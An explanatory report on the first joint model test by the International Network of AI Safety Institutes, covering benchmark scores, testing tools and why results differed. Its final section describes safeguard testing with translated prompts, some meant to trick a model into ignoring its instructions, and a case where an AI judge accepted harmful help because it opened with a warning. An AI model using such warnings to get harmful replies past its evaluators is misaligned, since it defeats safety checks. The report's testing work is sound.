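# The UK AI Safety Institute's part in the International Network's first joint model test

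## How the exercise was set up and who did what

In October and November 2024, government institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested one language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on three public sets of questions. They published their scores side by side for two of the three sets. This pilot was the first joint test by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network), a group of government bodies that study and test advanced AI. Britain's member was the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), which the government founded in November 2023 and renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

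### The Network and its British member

The Network began with the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024 and the UK government published. In it, the leaders affirmed a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". They wanted their institutes' technical methods to be compatible and said they might exchange evaluations or create them jointly, but they named no particular test and set no dates.

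The network's membership changed before its first meeting. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but were not among the ten initial members. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that the US government confirmed Kenya as the last of the ten in September. The others were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, whose institute was the first chair.

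The ten members differed widely in budget and maturity. Shortly before the first meeting, CSIS found that Kenya and Australia had not yet said clearly whether they would set up an institute, and that several other members' institutes, including Singapore's, were still hiring. Most annual budgets were around $10 million, while UK AISI's was about £50 million. CSIS suggested that the more mature American, British and Singaporean institutes could do more of the work for the time being. Those three led the pilot. The Network never explained why, but the obvious guess is that they were chosen for their maturity.

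The members agreed a short statement of purpose for the meeting, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement*. On testing, they wrote that they planned to work towards common best practices, and that this work "may include conducting joint testing exercises". By the time the US government announced the statement on 20 November 2024, they had one such exercise to present.

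UK AISI had more testing experience than most institutes in the pilot. It was the first institute of its kind, and the UK government put its initial funding at £100 million in *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*. In *Our First Year*, published a week before the Network met, the institute's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, reported that it had evaluated 16 models and run several joint tests with the US government. They expected the meeting to "start building the institutional muscle of coordination and cooperation". They did not mention the pilot, although it must have been nearly finished.

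The Network's pilot tested a model on school arithmetic, which was quite different from the institute's ordinary work. Ilott and Leung described the institute's usual tests, which covered cyber-attack skills, chemical and biological misuse, models acting autonomously, and the strength of the safeguards that developers build in.

### What a model test consists of

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. Suppose one question is how much money a baker takes if she sells 12 loaves in the morning and 7 in the afternoon, at £2 each. The right answer is 38. Before giving a model that question, the tester has to make several decisions, each of which can change the score.

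The tester may first show the model some worked examples, which is called few-shot prompting. "Eight-shot" means eight examples and "zero-shot" means none. The examples give the model a pattern to follow, including the format of its answer. The tester may also ask for a chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning (12 plus 7 is 19, and 19 times 2 is 38) before it answers. Models often do better at arithmetic this way, but their replies are longer.

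A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token. The temperature setting controls how much chance enters the choice. At zero, the model always takes the most probable token, which makes the test largely but not fully repeatable. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance that the Network issued under its later name, NAAIMES, warns that replies vary even at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests.

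A token limit restricts the length of the reply. If the model reasons at length and reaches the limit before it writes "38", there is no answer to mark.

The last step is output parsing, in which software picks the final answer out of the reply. Software that takes the last number it finds would read "She takes £38 for her 19 loaves" as 19 and mark a correct reply wrong. This error would not be visible in the final percentage.

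Two teams can therefore give the same questions to the same model and get different scores, even if both report their results accurately. The pilot was meant to find out how far this happens between governments.

### One model and three familiar benchmarks

The timetable was tight. The US government announced the dates of the first meeting, 20 and 21 November, only on 18 September, in a notice of the San Francisco convening (2024) from NIST, the US standards agency that housed the American institute. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, testing ran from October into November, and technical experts met weekly to coordinate it and review the results. That allows for at most seven or eight meetings before the report came out.

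All three teams tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, which means that Meta lets people download its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and run it on their own machines. The institutes gave no reason for picking it, but one practical reason was presumably that each of them could run an open model without the developer's cooperation. The British and American governments had already included a plan for "at least one joint testing exercise on a publicly accessible model" in their memorandum of April 2024, according to the UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024). "Publicly accessible" is broader than "open-weight", since it would also cover a closed model that anyone can use through a website.

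Another test from the same week makes the inference more plausible. TIME reported that the British and American institutes had just shared preliminary findings on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested the model before its release, so they depended on Anthropic for access, and they covered biological and cyber capabilities as well as safeguards. Such work is hard to share. Ilott and Leung wrote that UK AISI could not publish all its results because they often contain sensitive material, and CSIS noted that institutes might face legal limits on sharing sensitive information about models. For the pilot, three governments had to be able to read each other's code and records, and little of that material was sensitive because the model was open and the questions were public.

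Someone has to host an open model, though, and one this large is expensive to run, so people often store its weights at reduced precision (quantization), which can change its answers slightly. The institutes listed quantization, cloud hosting and hardware in their report among the things that may shift a score, but did not publish which arrangements each had used.

The three benchmarks were all public:

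- GSM8K consists of grade-school mathematics problems in words, much like the baker's.
- SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension. Some of its questions have no answer in the passage, and a model that supplies a plausible one anyway has made it up, or "hallucinated".
- MMMLU, the multilingual one, let the testers compare the model's performance across fourteen languages.

NIST described the first topic as "general academic knowledge" in its fact sheet on the Network's launch (2024). That description is broader than GSM8K, which consists of grade-school maths word problems.

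The members knew that these benchmarks were weak tests for such a capable model. In a note to the list of benchmarks, the Network described them as "likely saturated", especially GSM8K and SQuAD2.0, meaning that the best models all score too high for the tests to distinguish between them. NAAIMES now asks evaluators of leading models to pay special attention to saturation before choosing a test, so at first sight, the choice looks like a mistake.

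An old, familiar benchmark was a reasonable choice for what the members wanted to find out. They said they wanted to learn about the process of running benchmarks together and did not expect novel results. The pilot tested only one model, so there was nothing to rank, but nobody knew whether three competent teams would get the same score for it. Many people have published scores on a familiar benchmark, so a team with an odd result can tell that something has gone wrong. The public questions may also have been in the model's training data, which would inflate its scores, but this would affect all three teams and so do little harm to a comparison between them.

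The more serious drawback is that an easy test may understate how much prompting matters, because a better prompt can barely raise the score of a model that already gets nearly everything right. Even so, the first GSM8K results differed by more than five percentage points.

### Running the tests and publishing the report

The three teams agreed on the model, the benchmarks and a broad approach, but did not follow a single fixed protocol. Each team chose its own temperature, limits on reply length and prompt wording, and recorded those choices. For SQuAD2.0, they varied the prompts to see what difference it would make. They also used two testing tools, UK AISI's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. The written record of settings mattered most, because without it the teams could not have traced the differences between their three scores.

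After the first runs, the teams debugged their code together, analysed the results, and then discussed preliminary findings with the other members. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published the report on 20 November, the day the San Francisco meeting opened.

The US Departments of Commerce and State jointly hosted that meeting. Experts from the member governments met with AI developers, academics, civil society groups, and scientists from governments outside the Network. The agenda covered the risks of synthetic content such as faked images, the testing of foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which developers build their products), and risk assessment for advanced AI. The joint test was the members' contribution to the work on testing foundation models. NIST described it as a pilot for broader joint testing ahead of the AI Action Summit in Paris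 in February 2025.

### Who ran which benchmark

The institutes never set out the division of labour in one place. The following table reconstructs it from the results they published.

| Institute | Benchmark | Published result? |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | GSM8K | Yes |
| United Kingdom | SQuAD2.0 | Yes |
| United Kingdom | MMMLU | No |
| United States | GSM8K | Yes |
| United States | SQuAD2.0 | Yes |
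| United States | MMMLU | In words only, without scores |
| Singapore | GSM8K | Yes |
| Singapore | SQuAD2.0 | Yes |
| Singapore | MMMLU | No |

The Network's report is inconsistent about who ran the third benchmark, MMMLU. In the methodology section, the institutes write that all three tested the model on GSM8K, SQuAD2.0 and MMMLU. In the findings, they credit only the American institute with running MMMLU and report no results for it from London or Singapore. The most likely explanation is that the methodology section was loosely drafted and meant that the institutes covered the three benchmarks between them. UK AISI could conceivably have run MMMLU and withheld its result, but nothing in the report suggests this, and the institutes printed each team's score side by side for the other two benchmarks. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) reviewed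 the documents from the Network's joint tests to establish what each member did, and they also attribute the MMMLU run to the United States.

UK AISI helped lead the exercise and produced scores on mathematics and reading comprehension. On the published evidence, it did not test the model's languages, so it would be wrong to credit it with a third of everything. There is no public information on who proposed the benchmarks, chaired the weekly meetings or drafted the report, or on how many British staff took part.

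Even less is on record about the other seven members. The three leads tested the model "with input from other Network Members" but did not itemise that input. The wider membership discussed the preliminary findings and held a virtual roundtable on the MMMLU results, where participants concluded that working with native speakers might make testing across languages more balanced. Beyond that, Adan and colleagues list the seven members' roles as undocumented, and they caution that these roles may simply have gone unreported. The American team found that the model did substantially worse in Swahili and Yoruba than in English. Adan and colleagues point out that no African role in that analysis is documented, although Kenya, where Swahili is an official language, was one of the ten members.

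## Inspect and what the UK brought to the tests

UK AISI brought both its scores and Inspect, software it had written for its own evaluations and then released publicly, to the pilot. In software like this, testers make most of the decisions that can affect a score, some of them without noticing, by keeping a default setting.

### How Inspect runs a maths test

UK AISI explains in its user guide that an Inspect test, or "task", has three parts: a dataset of questions with correct answers, a solver that gets an answer from the model, and a scorer that marks it. Inspect also keeps a log of the run. In a walk-through that seems to predate the pilot, UK AISI used GSM8K to show how the parts fit together.

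Inspect downloads the dataset of maths problems from Hugging Face, a website where people share datasets and models. Each record has a question and a worked solution, with the final number after four hash signs. One problem is to work out how many pages James writes in a year if he writes a 3-page letter to 2 friends twice a week, and the answer is 624. A short function splits the solution at the hash signs. It saves 624 as the target for marking and stores the reasoning in case the tester wants to use the problem as a worked example. When loading the dataset, the tester chooses which portion to use and how many questions to run.

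The **solver** assembles the prompt and sends it to the model. The prompt starts with worked examples, by default ten problems drawn at random from the dataset. A fixed "seed" number keeps the draw the same every time. The solver then puts the question in a template with instructions to solve the problem step by step, which produces a chain of thought, and to finish with a line that starts with "ANSWER:".

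Temperature and the token limit are general settings in Inspect that take effect when the solver calls the model. A tester who sets neither gets the defaults. According to UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026), the developers raised the default token limit from 1,024 to 2,048 on 16 August 2024, a few weeks before the pilot. Two teams with the same test script, one using July's version of Inspect and the other September's, could therefore have let a model reason at different lengths. The default can also depend on the host. In December the developers set it to 2,048 for Llama models on Microsoft's Azure service, because 4,096 caused an error with Llama 3.1.

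For GSM8K, the scorer compares the number at the end of the reply with the target, ignoring dollar signs, commas and a final full stop, so "ANSWER: $624." is correct if the target is 624. A reply cut short by the token limit lacks the ANSWER line, so the scorer will almost certainly mark it wrong. The August update also fixed a bug that stopped this scorer from correctly recognising numbers with full stops in them.

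SQuAD2.0 needs a different scorer because its answers are phrases. In the version that Inspect Evals' *SQuAD* documents, the model gets a Wikipedia paragraph and a question, and should reply "unanswerable" if the paragraph has no answer. The scorer calculates an F1 score, which combines precision (how much of the reply is in the target) with recall (how much of the target is in the reply). Suppose the target is "unanswerable" and the model replies "unanswerable from this passage". The reply is correct, but the three extra words reduce precision to 1/4. Recall is 1, so F1 is 2 × (1/4 × 1) ÷ (1/4 + 1), or 0.4 instead of 1.

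Inspect's log records the prompts, the replies and the reason each reply stopped. Since 30 September 2024, Inspect has labelled replies cut off by the token limit "max_tokens". A tester who suspects that the limit affected the results can search for that label instead of guessing from the final percentage.

Two teams that both use Inspect may still run different versions of the same benchmark. Hugging Face's *GSM8K* page includes a separate definition of the benchmark for Inspect, in which the model has to put its final answer inside a "boxed" command, used in mathematical typesetting. UK AISI's template includes an instruction that the model need not use that command. The Hugging Face version also runs every question four times. A scorer written for one answer format might miss answers in the other.

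The software was also changing while the institutes were testing. UK AISI released thirteen versions of Inspect between 1 October and 18 November 2024. An update on 23 October removed a stray formatting marker from Llama models' replies. UK AISI released two versions on 4 November, the second to undo a change that had disrupted some scoring. Perhaps none of these changes affected the pilot's results, but reproducing a score requires the version number as well as the settings, and the institutes did not publish which version they used.

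### From in-house tool to shared library

UK AISI released the first version of Inspect on 21 April 2024, and the government announced it on 10 May. In the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said he hoped Inspect could be "a building block for AI Safety Institutes, research organisations, and academia". The Network's founding statement followed on 21 May.

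Inspect has an MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and pass on the code. Allaire (2024), in *Case Study*, argued that openness builds trust because outsiders can check the institute's methods. Allaire leads Inspect's development and so is an interested party, but the argument suits the pilot, because an engineer in Singapore could read the British marking code without waiting for permission.

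On 13 November, a week before the pilot's results came out, UK AISI announced Inspect Evals, a companion library of dozens of ready-made benchmarks. It had built the library with Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, and Canada's Vector Institute. Allaire wrote in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that the aim was to stop organisations from each writing a private version of the same benchmark, which duplicated work and left the versions without outside review. By then, more than 50 people had contributed to Inspect itself, including some from other AI safety institutes.

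Allaire did not name GSM8K or SQuAD in the announcement, but the library very probably held both. UK AISI already had GSM8K among its Inspect examples and had added SQuAD on 14 September. Both are in its current catalogue, *Inspect Evals*.

It is unclear whether the British team used those versions. Inspect Evals' *GSM8K* lists ten worked examples as the library's default, while the pilot used eight. Changing the number takes one setting, so the team could have started from the ready-made code or written its own.

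Ready-made code would not have guaranteed matching results. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) explains that the library's maintainers check that each new benchmark reproduces a reference result to within 5%, and investigate when it does not. It describes such deviations as "fairly common", because benchmark authors often leave out details like the temperature. Contributors also have little money for testing, so they often check only a random 10–20% of the questions. A 5% tolerance is sensible for catching broken code, but it is nearly as wide as the gap that the three institutes had to explain on GSM8K.

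### Moonshot

Singapore launched Moonshot on 31 May 2024, three weeks after the British announcement. IMDA (2024), the Singapore government's media and communications authority, presented it as an open beta whose results even a non-technical user could understand. Inspect has a different audience, mostly people who write Python. Moonshot also has a Python library and a command line, but users can instead pick tests on a web page and read the results as charts.

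The AI Verify Foundation, which develops Moonshot, describes its parts in *Components of Moonshot*. A "recipe" combines datasets, prompt templates and metrics, and a "cookbook" is a collection of recipes. A metric is a marking rule, which can be as simple as an exact match or can use a second language model as the judge. A "connector" links Moonshot to the model under test, and its "endpoint" holds the access key, timeout and model-specific settings.

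A recipe is a short text file of settings. One example in the AI Verify Foundation's *aiverify-moonshot* measures how readily a model completes toxic sentences. It lists one dataset, one template, one metric and a grading scale that turns the score into a letter from A to E. Moonshot can also save the full prompts and replies in JSON, a common plain-text format for data. Its Apache licence is about as permissive as Inspect's, so each side could reuse the other's code.

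Two teams using Moonshot could also run different questions under the same benchmark name. Singapore AISI's *List of Datasets*, for the institute's edition of the software, has two GSM8K files, one of which contains only the test portion. The list includes datasets made for testing between institutes, so it may not match what Singapore had in October 2024.

The parts of the two platforms correspond roughly as follows:

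| Decision | Inspect | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|
| Which questions to ask | Dataset | Dataset |
| Prompt wording | Solver | Prompt template |
| Worked examples | Solver | Prompt template or dataset |
| Temperature and token limit | Settings for the model call | Connector endpoint |
| Finding and marking the answer | Scorer | Metric |
| Record of prompts and replies | Log | JSON results file |

### What interoperability would require

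The International Network of AI Safety Institutes gave one reason for using two platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, which was to start a conversation about making testing toolkits work together. The members published no comparison of the two, so nobody outside the institutes can tell whether the model would have scored differently on one than on the other with everything else equal.

For the platforms to be interchangeable on a test like GSM8K, they would first have to send the model identical text, including the wording of the question, the order of the worked examples and their place in the conversation. This is feasible for a single question and reply. It is harder for more elaborate tests, because an Inspect solver is a program that can run a model through many turns with tools such as a web search. A recipe made of a dataset, a template and a metric has no obvious way to specify such a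 process.

The platforms would also need the same rule for finding and marking an answer. Testers can check this without running the model again by feeding one set of saved replies to both scorers. Any difference in the scores then comes from the marking.

Finally, each team would need to open the other's logs. Moonshot's were in JSON. Inspect's had been too, but on 12 November its developers made a smaller and faster binary format the default, while keeping JSON as an option and supplying a converter. Even with a common file format, the two platforms may label and arrange the same information differently. The three teams exchanged logs during the pilot but did not describe how. In a later exercise, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes used Inspect as the common tool for reading logs.

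### What the UK is known to have done

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes recorded the following about the British tests:

- On GSM8K, the team used eight worked examples and a chain of thought.
- On SQuAD2.0, it used no worked examples and no chain of thought, and gave the model only basic instructions.
- It published an error margin with both scores.
- It shared its code and logs with the American and Singaporean teams, and the three reviewed the transcripts together.

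The British team's temperature setting, token limits, prompts and eight examples have never been made public. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. The institutes mentioned only those two teams as sharing a set, so the British set was presumably different.

Judging by the error margin on its score, the UK team most likely ran the full test portion of GSM8K, which has 1,319 questions, and none of its other problems. The institutes did not define their error margins, but the figures look like standard errors, which estimate how much a score would vary from one sample of similar questions to another. When every answer is either right or wrong, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. The UK's GSM8K score was 94.8% with a margin of 0.6 points, which gives an n of about 1,370. Running all 8,500 problems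 would have produced a margin of about 0.2 points.

The members did not say which institute ran which platform. The UK presumably used Inspect, since it was the institute's own tool. UK AISI wrote in *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* that Inspect "powers many of" the institute's evaluations of the most advanced models. Singapore's institute likewise lists Moonshot among its own testing tools in *Our Works*.

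The margins of error fit this guess. Inspect's built-in scorers have reported a standard error since 2 August 2024, and the British and American scores came with margins of error, while Singapore's did not. This is weak evidence, because anyone can work out a standard error by hand. UK AISI does not appear to have said publicly which platform it used. Because interoperability was on the agenda, one or more teams may well have tried both.

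## Why three institutes got different scores from the same model

The first scores on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, ranged from 89.9% in Singapore to 96.4% in the United States, a gap of 6.5 percentage points. Most of that gap came from faults in the testing, which the teams found and fixed. The gap on SQuAD2.0 was 9.4 points, and it arose because the teams had deliberately prompted the model differently.

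### Debugging the arithmetic test

Although all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked for a chain of thought, their scores differed. After comparing code, logs and transcripts, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes attributed the differences to output parsing and the token limits for the model's reasoning. Singapore's score then rose to 96.2%, the only score the institutes marked as updated.

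A token limit can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong, as in this invented example. A school buys 14 boxes of 24 pencils and shares them equally among 8 classes, and the question is how many pencils each class gets. The model writes, "14 boxes of 24 pencils make 336 pencils. Sharing 336 pencils among 8 classes gives" and then reaches the limit. The next word would have been 42, the correct answer. Scoring software that takes the last number as the answer would record 8, while software that searches for a marked final answer would find none. Either way, the model loses the point, although the transcript clearly stops mid-sentence.

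The institutes did not say how much of the gap each fault caused. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) measured the two effects separately on GSM8K, using Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model. A 256-token limit cut off 59.2% of the replies, and the model scored 51.55%. A 1,024-token limit cut off 0.2%, and the model scored 93.18%. Verma also marked one set of saved replies under three parsing rules. Taking the last number gave 90.37%, and accepting only a number after four hash signs gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which searched for phrases such as "final answer", gave 54.59% because it sometimes picked up an intermediate step.

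Singapore's error was milder, but it still made the model look worse than it was. If Singapore ran all 1,319 test questions, the correction added about 83 right answers, and well over half of the model's apparent mistakes in the first run were faults in the test.

| Run | Score | Right (approx.) | Wrong (approx.) | Published margin | Calculated standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, first | 89.9% | 1,186 | 133 | None | 0.8 |
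| Singapore, corrected | 96.2% | 1,269 | 50 | None | 0.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 1,250 | 69 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| United States | 96.4% | 1,271 | 48 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

### The 21 questions between London and Washington

After the debugging, the American score was still 1.6 points, or about 21 questions, above the British one. Whether that gap needs explaining depends on how much a score could vary by chance.

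*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends publishing a standard error with every score. For 1,319 questions marked right or wrong, the standard error is √(0.948 × 0.052/1,319), or 0.6 points, for the UK and 0.5 for the US. These figures match the margins the institutes published, so each margin is almost certainly one standard error.

Many publications, including *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) by Meta's Llama Team, use the same plus-or-minus sign for a 95% confidence interval, which is 1.96 times as wide. In that format, the British result would be 94.8 ± 1.2.

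If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.6² + 0.5²), or about 0.8 points. The gap of 1.6 points is therefore about two standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The gap between Singapore's first score and the American one was nearly seven standard errors, so chance was not a plausible explanation for it.

The runs were not really independent, though, because both teams gave the same model the same kind of questions, and probably exactly the same ones, so a hard question was likely to lower both scores. For such cases, Miller recommends a paired comparison, which counts only the questions that one run got right and the other got wrong. If the American run got 21 questions right that the British run missed, and the British run got none right that the American run missed, the gap would be about 21/√21, or 4.6 standard errors. If the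 two runs had no mistakes in common, they would disagree on 117 questions, 69 in one direction and 48 in the other, and the same gap would be 21/√117, or 1.9 standard errors. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, but calculating it would require the results for each question, which the institutes did not publish.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If that were true of the pilot, the gap in the independent calculation would shrink to about one standard error. A small real difference between the British and American set-ups still seems more likely than chance, but the evidence is weak.

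The worked examples are an obvious possible cause. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples and their scores differed by 0.2 points, while the British team presumably used others. Examples can change scores a great deal. Verma put the same five examples in five different orders before questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and Qwen3-8B's accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. Llama 3.1 405B is probably much less sensitive. The Llama Team varied the answer labels in the examples on the same benchmark, and the model's scores barely changed.

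A remaining difference in parsing could explain the gap just as well. The two stricter rules in Verma's test were both reasonable, but they disagreed by 33 questions on identical text, more than the 21 here. Prompt wording, temperature and hosting could also explain it. Nobody outside the institutes can tell which explanation is right, and the institutes did not say whether they had tried to find out.

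### How the scores compare with Meta's

Meta's own test is similar enough to serve as a check. Meta's *Llama 3 Evaluation Details* reports that the company also used eight examples with a chain of thought and set a limit of 1,024 tokens. The 405B model scored 96.8%. The American and corrected Singaporean scores are within about one standard error of that. The British score is two points lower, or about 26 questions, so the British set-up is the one that differs from the other three.

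Meta's figure is for the version of the model it had trained to follow instructions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives 89.0% for the base version, which had not had that training. The institutes never specified which version they tested, but their final scores clearly indicate that it was the instruction-trained one. Singapore's initial 89.9% happens to be very close to the base model's score. Someone with only that number might well have concluded that Singapore had loaded the wrong model, and the logs were needed to rule that out.

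Outsiders have found gaps of similar size. *GSM8K Evaluation Result*, a post by the user tanliboy on the Hugging Face website, reported 76.95% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, against Meta's 84.5%. tanliboy had shown the model five examples, while Meta showed it eight. The testing software also scored the run under a stricter parsing rule, which gave 75.21%.

### How SQuAD2.0 is marked

*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD2.0, which added more than 50,000 unanswerable questions to an older dataset. Paid writers came up with questions that a paragraph could not answer, though it contained a plausible wrong answer. One paragraph mentions "a 1937 treaty prohibiting the hunting of right and gray whales" and, just afterwards, the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940.

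Suppose the question is which animals the treaty protected. The target answer is "right and gray whales", and the model replies "hunting of right and gray whales". Recall is 1, but the two extra words lower precision to 4/6, so F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.8 instead of 1.

Now suppose the question is what the treaty was called, and the paragraph does not include its name. Under the original rules, a model scores 1 if it declines to answer and 0 if it gives any answer, such as "Bald Eagle Protection Act". The final score is the average over all questions, usually multiplied by 100.

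The development set is the portion published for people building and tuning systems. About half of its 11,873 questions are unanswerable, so a program that declined every question would score about 50. The human answers that Rajpurkar and colleagues collected scored 89.0.

### What better prompting was worth

The three teams' prompts and scores were as follows.

| Institute | Worked examples | Chain of thought | Instructions | F1 |
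|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | None | No | Basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| United States | None | Yes | Prescriptive | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The American team had also spent extra time optimising its prompt for this benchmark.

Chance cannot explain these gaps. The margins are consistent with one standard error on the full development set. They are probably too small, because SQuAD has several questions on each paragraph and a model that misreads a paragraph may get all of them wrong. Miller found that allowing for such clusters of questions tripled the standard error on DROP, another reading test. Even if the pilot's margins were three times as large, the gap between the British and American scores would be about six standard errors.

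The American prompt differed from the British one in both its chain of thought and its instructions, so the 9.4-point gap between their scores cannot be assigned to either. Two more runs would have separated the effects, one with a chain of thought and basic instructions, the other with prescriptive instructions and no chain of thought. The only difference the institutes reported between Singapore and the UK was the number of examples. This is the best explanation for the 4.2-point gap between them, although the exact wording and the software may also have differed.

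It is unclear whether the American prompt made the model read better. Its prescriptive instructions might have been to copy from the paragraph the shortest phrase that answered the question, which would raise the F1 score of the whale answer from 0.8 to 1 without the model understanding any more. Checking this would require the prompts, which have not been published.

The published scores are also a poor measure of hallucination, which was the institutes' reason for choosing this benchmark. Only the unanswerable half of the questions tests for it directly. A model that scored 90 on the answerable half and about 57 on the unanswerable half would get the British team's total of 73.3. A model with those two scores reversed would get the same total but make up answers far less often. Separate scores for the two halves would have been more useful than the total.

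### Which score is right

None of the three SQuAD2.0 scores is wrong in the way Singapore's first GSM8K score was, but they measure different things. The American 82.7 is the best guide of the three to what the model can do when a skilled person tries to get the most out of it, though a better prompt might score even higher. The British 73.3 is a better guide to how the model handles a plain request. When comparing two models, the level of the scores matters less than treating both models the same way, including putting the same effort into their prompts.

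The first purpose is often the most important for a safety institute. If a team is checking whether a model can help with a cyber-attack, a low score under a basic prompt offers little reassurance, because an attacker may prompt the model better. On this benchmark, a government that relied on the British set-up alone would have underestimated the model by at least nine points. The British team used a basic prompt as part of a deliberate comparison.

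If a team optimises a prompt by repeatedly adjusting it until the score on a particular set of questions goes up, some of the gain may not carry over to new questions. Teams usually guard against this by tuning the prompt on one set and reporting the score on another. The institutes did not say whether the American team had done this.

The institutes reported how performance varied across the different prompting strategies. This is more honest than giving a single number, because a reader who sees "73 to 83" will know that the prompt matters. But three prompts written by three teams are a small and arbitrary sample, and the top of the range depends on how long the most determined team kept trying to improve its prompt. The range is most useful when each score comes with a description of the prompt and the effort behind it, but the institutes gave only a few words on each.

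Meta's results do not help here because Meta ran SQuAD2.0 only on the base model, with one worked example, and counted only exact matches. It also included the earlier questions about each paragraph, with their correct answers, in the prompt. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the 405B model's score as 81.8, but Meta's model card gives it as 89.3. The lower figure matches the 70B model's score, so it may be a copying error.

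### The languages test

The model did better in English than in any other language on MMMLU, which apparently only the American team ran. Without scores by language, readers can't tell how far behind Yoruba and Swahili were.

The team's method may have contributed to the gap, because it gave the model worked examples of reasoning in English even when the question was in another language, such as Yoruba. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes suggested that future tests could give examples in each of the fourteen languages, which might help the model reason more consistently.

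Translating the examples would probably not close the gap. For its own multilingual version of MMLU, the Llama Team translated the questions and examples, but not the instructions. The 405B model averaged 83.2% across seven languages, compared with 87.3% on the English test. Meta officially supports all seven, which include German, Spanish and Hindi, but not Yoruba or Swahili, and only 8% of the model's initial training data was multilingual text. Lack of training is therefore more likely to be the main cause, though the English examples may have lowered the scores further. Running the Swahili questions with English examples and again with Swahili ones would show how much the examples matter.

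### Agreeing on methods in advance

The institutes discussed two remedies, pre-registration and an agreed way to report negative results. They did not say that they had adopted either.

Pre-registration means writing down the plan before running the test. For GSM8K, the plan would have included the eight examples, the token limit and the parsing rule, and the teams would probably have noticed that their limits differed before they had any scores. A written plan also gives people something to check even when the results look fine. The teams looked for faults because their scores disagreed. If all three had used the same faulty parser, the scores might have agreed, and nobody would have had a reason to open the logs.

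A pre-registered plan can also contain mistakes. *CleanScore* (2026) describes a study that had much the same problem on GSM8K as Singapore. Its registered limit of 320 tokens cut off 40.7% of one model's replies and 29.8% of another's, and both models usually gave their answers in a format other than the registered one. Before rerunning anything, the researchers logged an amendment with a limit of 768 tokens and a parser that accepted the other format. They committed to printing the new result beside the original. The pilot's institutes similarly printed Singapore's 89.9 next to the corrected 96.2, although they had not registered a plan.

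The second remedy is to report results that teams tend to leave out, such as a prompt that made no difference or a rerun that failed to explain a gap. For SQuAD2.0, a list of the prompts the American team tried and dropped would show how much work it took to reach 82.7, and whether most sensible prompts scored close to that or only one did.

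## What later joint tests kept and changed

The US government had presented the pilot as practice for broader joint testing before the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The members barely met that timetable, dating the report on their second exercise 11–12 February, the week of the summit. In July they published a report on a third exercise. In both later exercises, they tried to agree on their methods before testing instead of reconciling them afterwards.

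### The second exercise

The second exercise was broader than the pilot because all ten members had some part in it. It had two strands, one on languages led by Singapore and Japan and one on cybersecurity led by the UK, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

The languages strand tested safeguards, the training that makes a model decline harmful requests. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The exercise started with 699 English prompts, many of which asked for help with crime, copyright infringement or prying into someone's private life, or tried to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. The members translated these into nine other languages, producing more than 6,000 new prompts. Singapore ran them on two open-weight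 models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, using Moonshot. A third model and people who knew the language both judged whether each reply was acceptable. Where they disagreed, the human verdict counted.

On average, the human markers accepted 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's. The judge disagreed with the human markers on 18.9% of the Japanese replies and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. The most common disagreement was over replies that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help, which the judge accepted because of the warning. For example, one prompt asked whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what condition the hair had to be in. The judge accepted this reply, but the human marker rejected it.

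In the pilot, the teams could fix a marking fault because everyone knew the right answer to a maths problem, but in this test the right mark was debatable. The Canadian team, which marked the Cantonese replies, pointed out that copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* expired in Canada in 2016, so a prompt meant as a request to break the law was no longer one there.

In another change, Kenyan staff marked the Swahili replies and wrote the analysis, in line with the advice from the pilot's roundtable.

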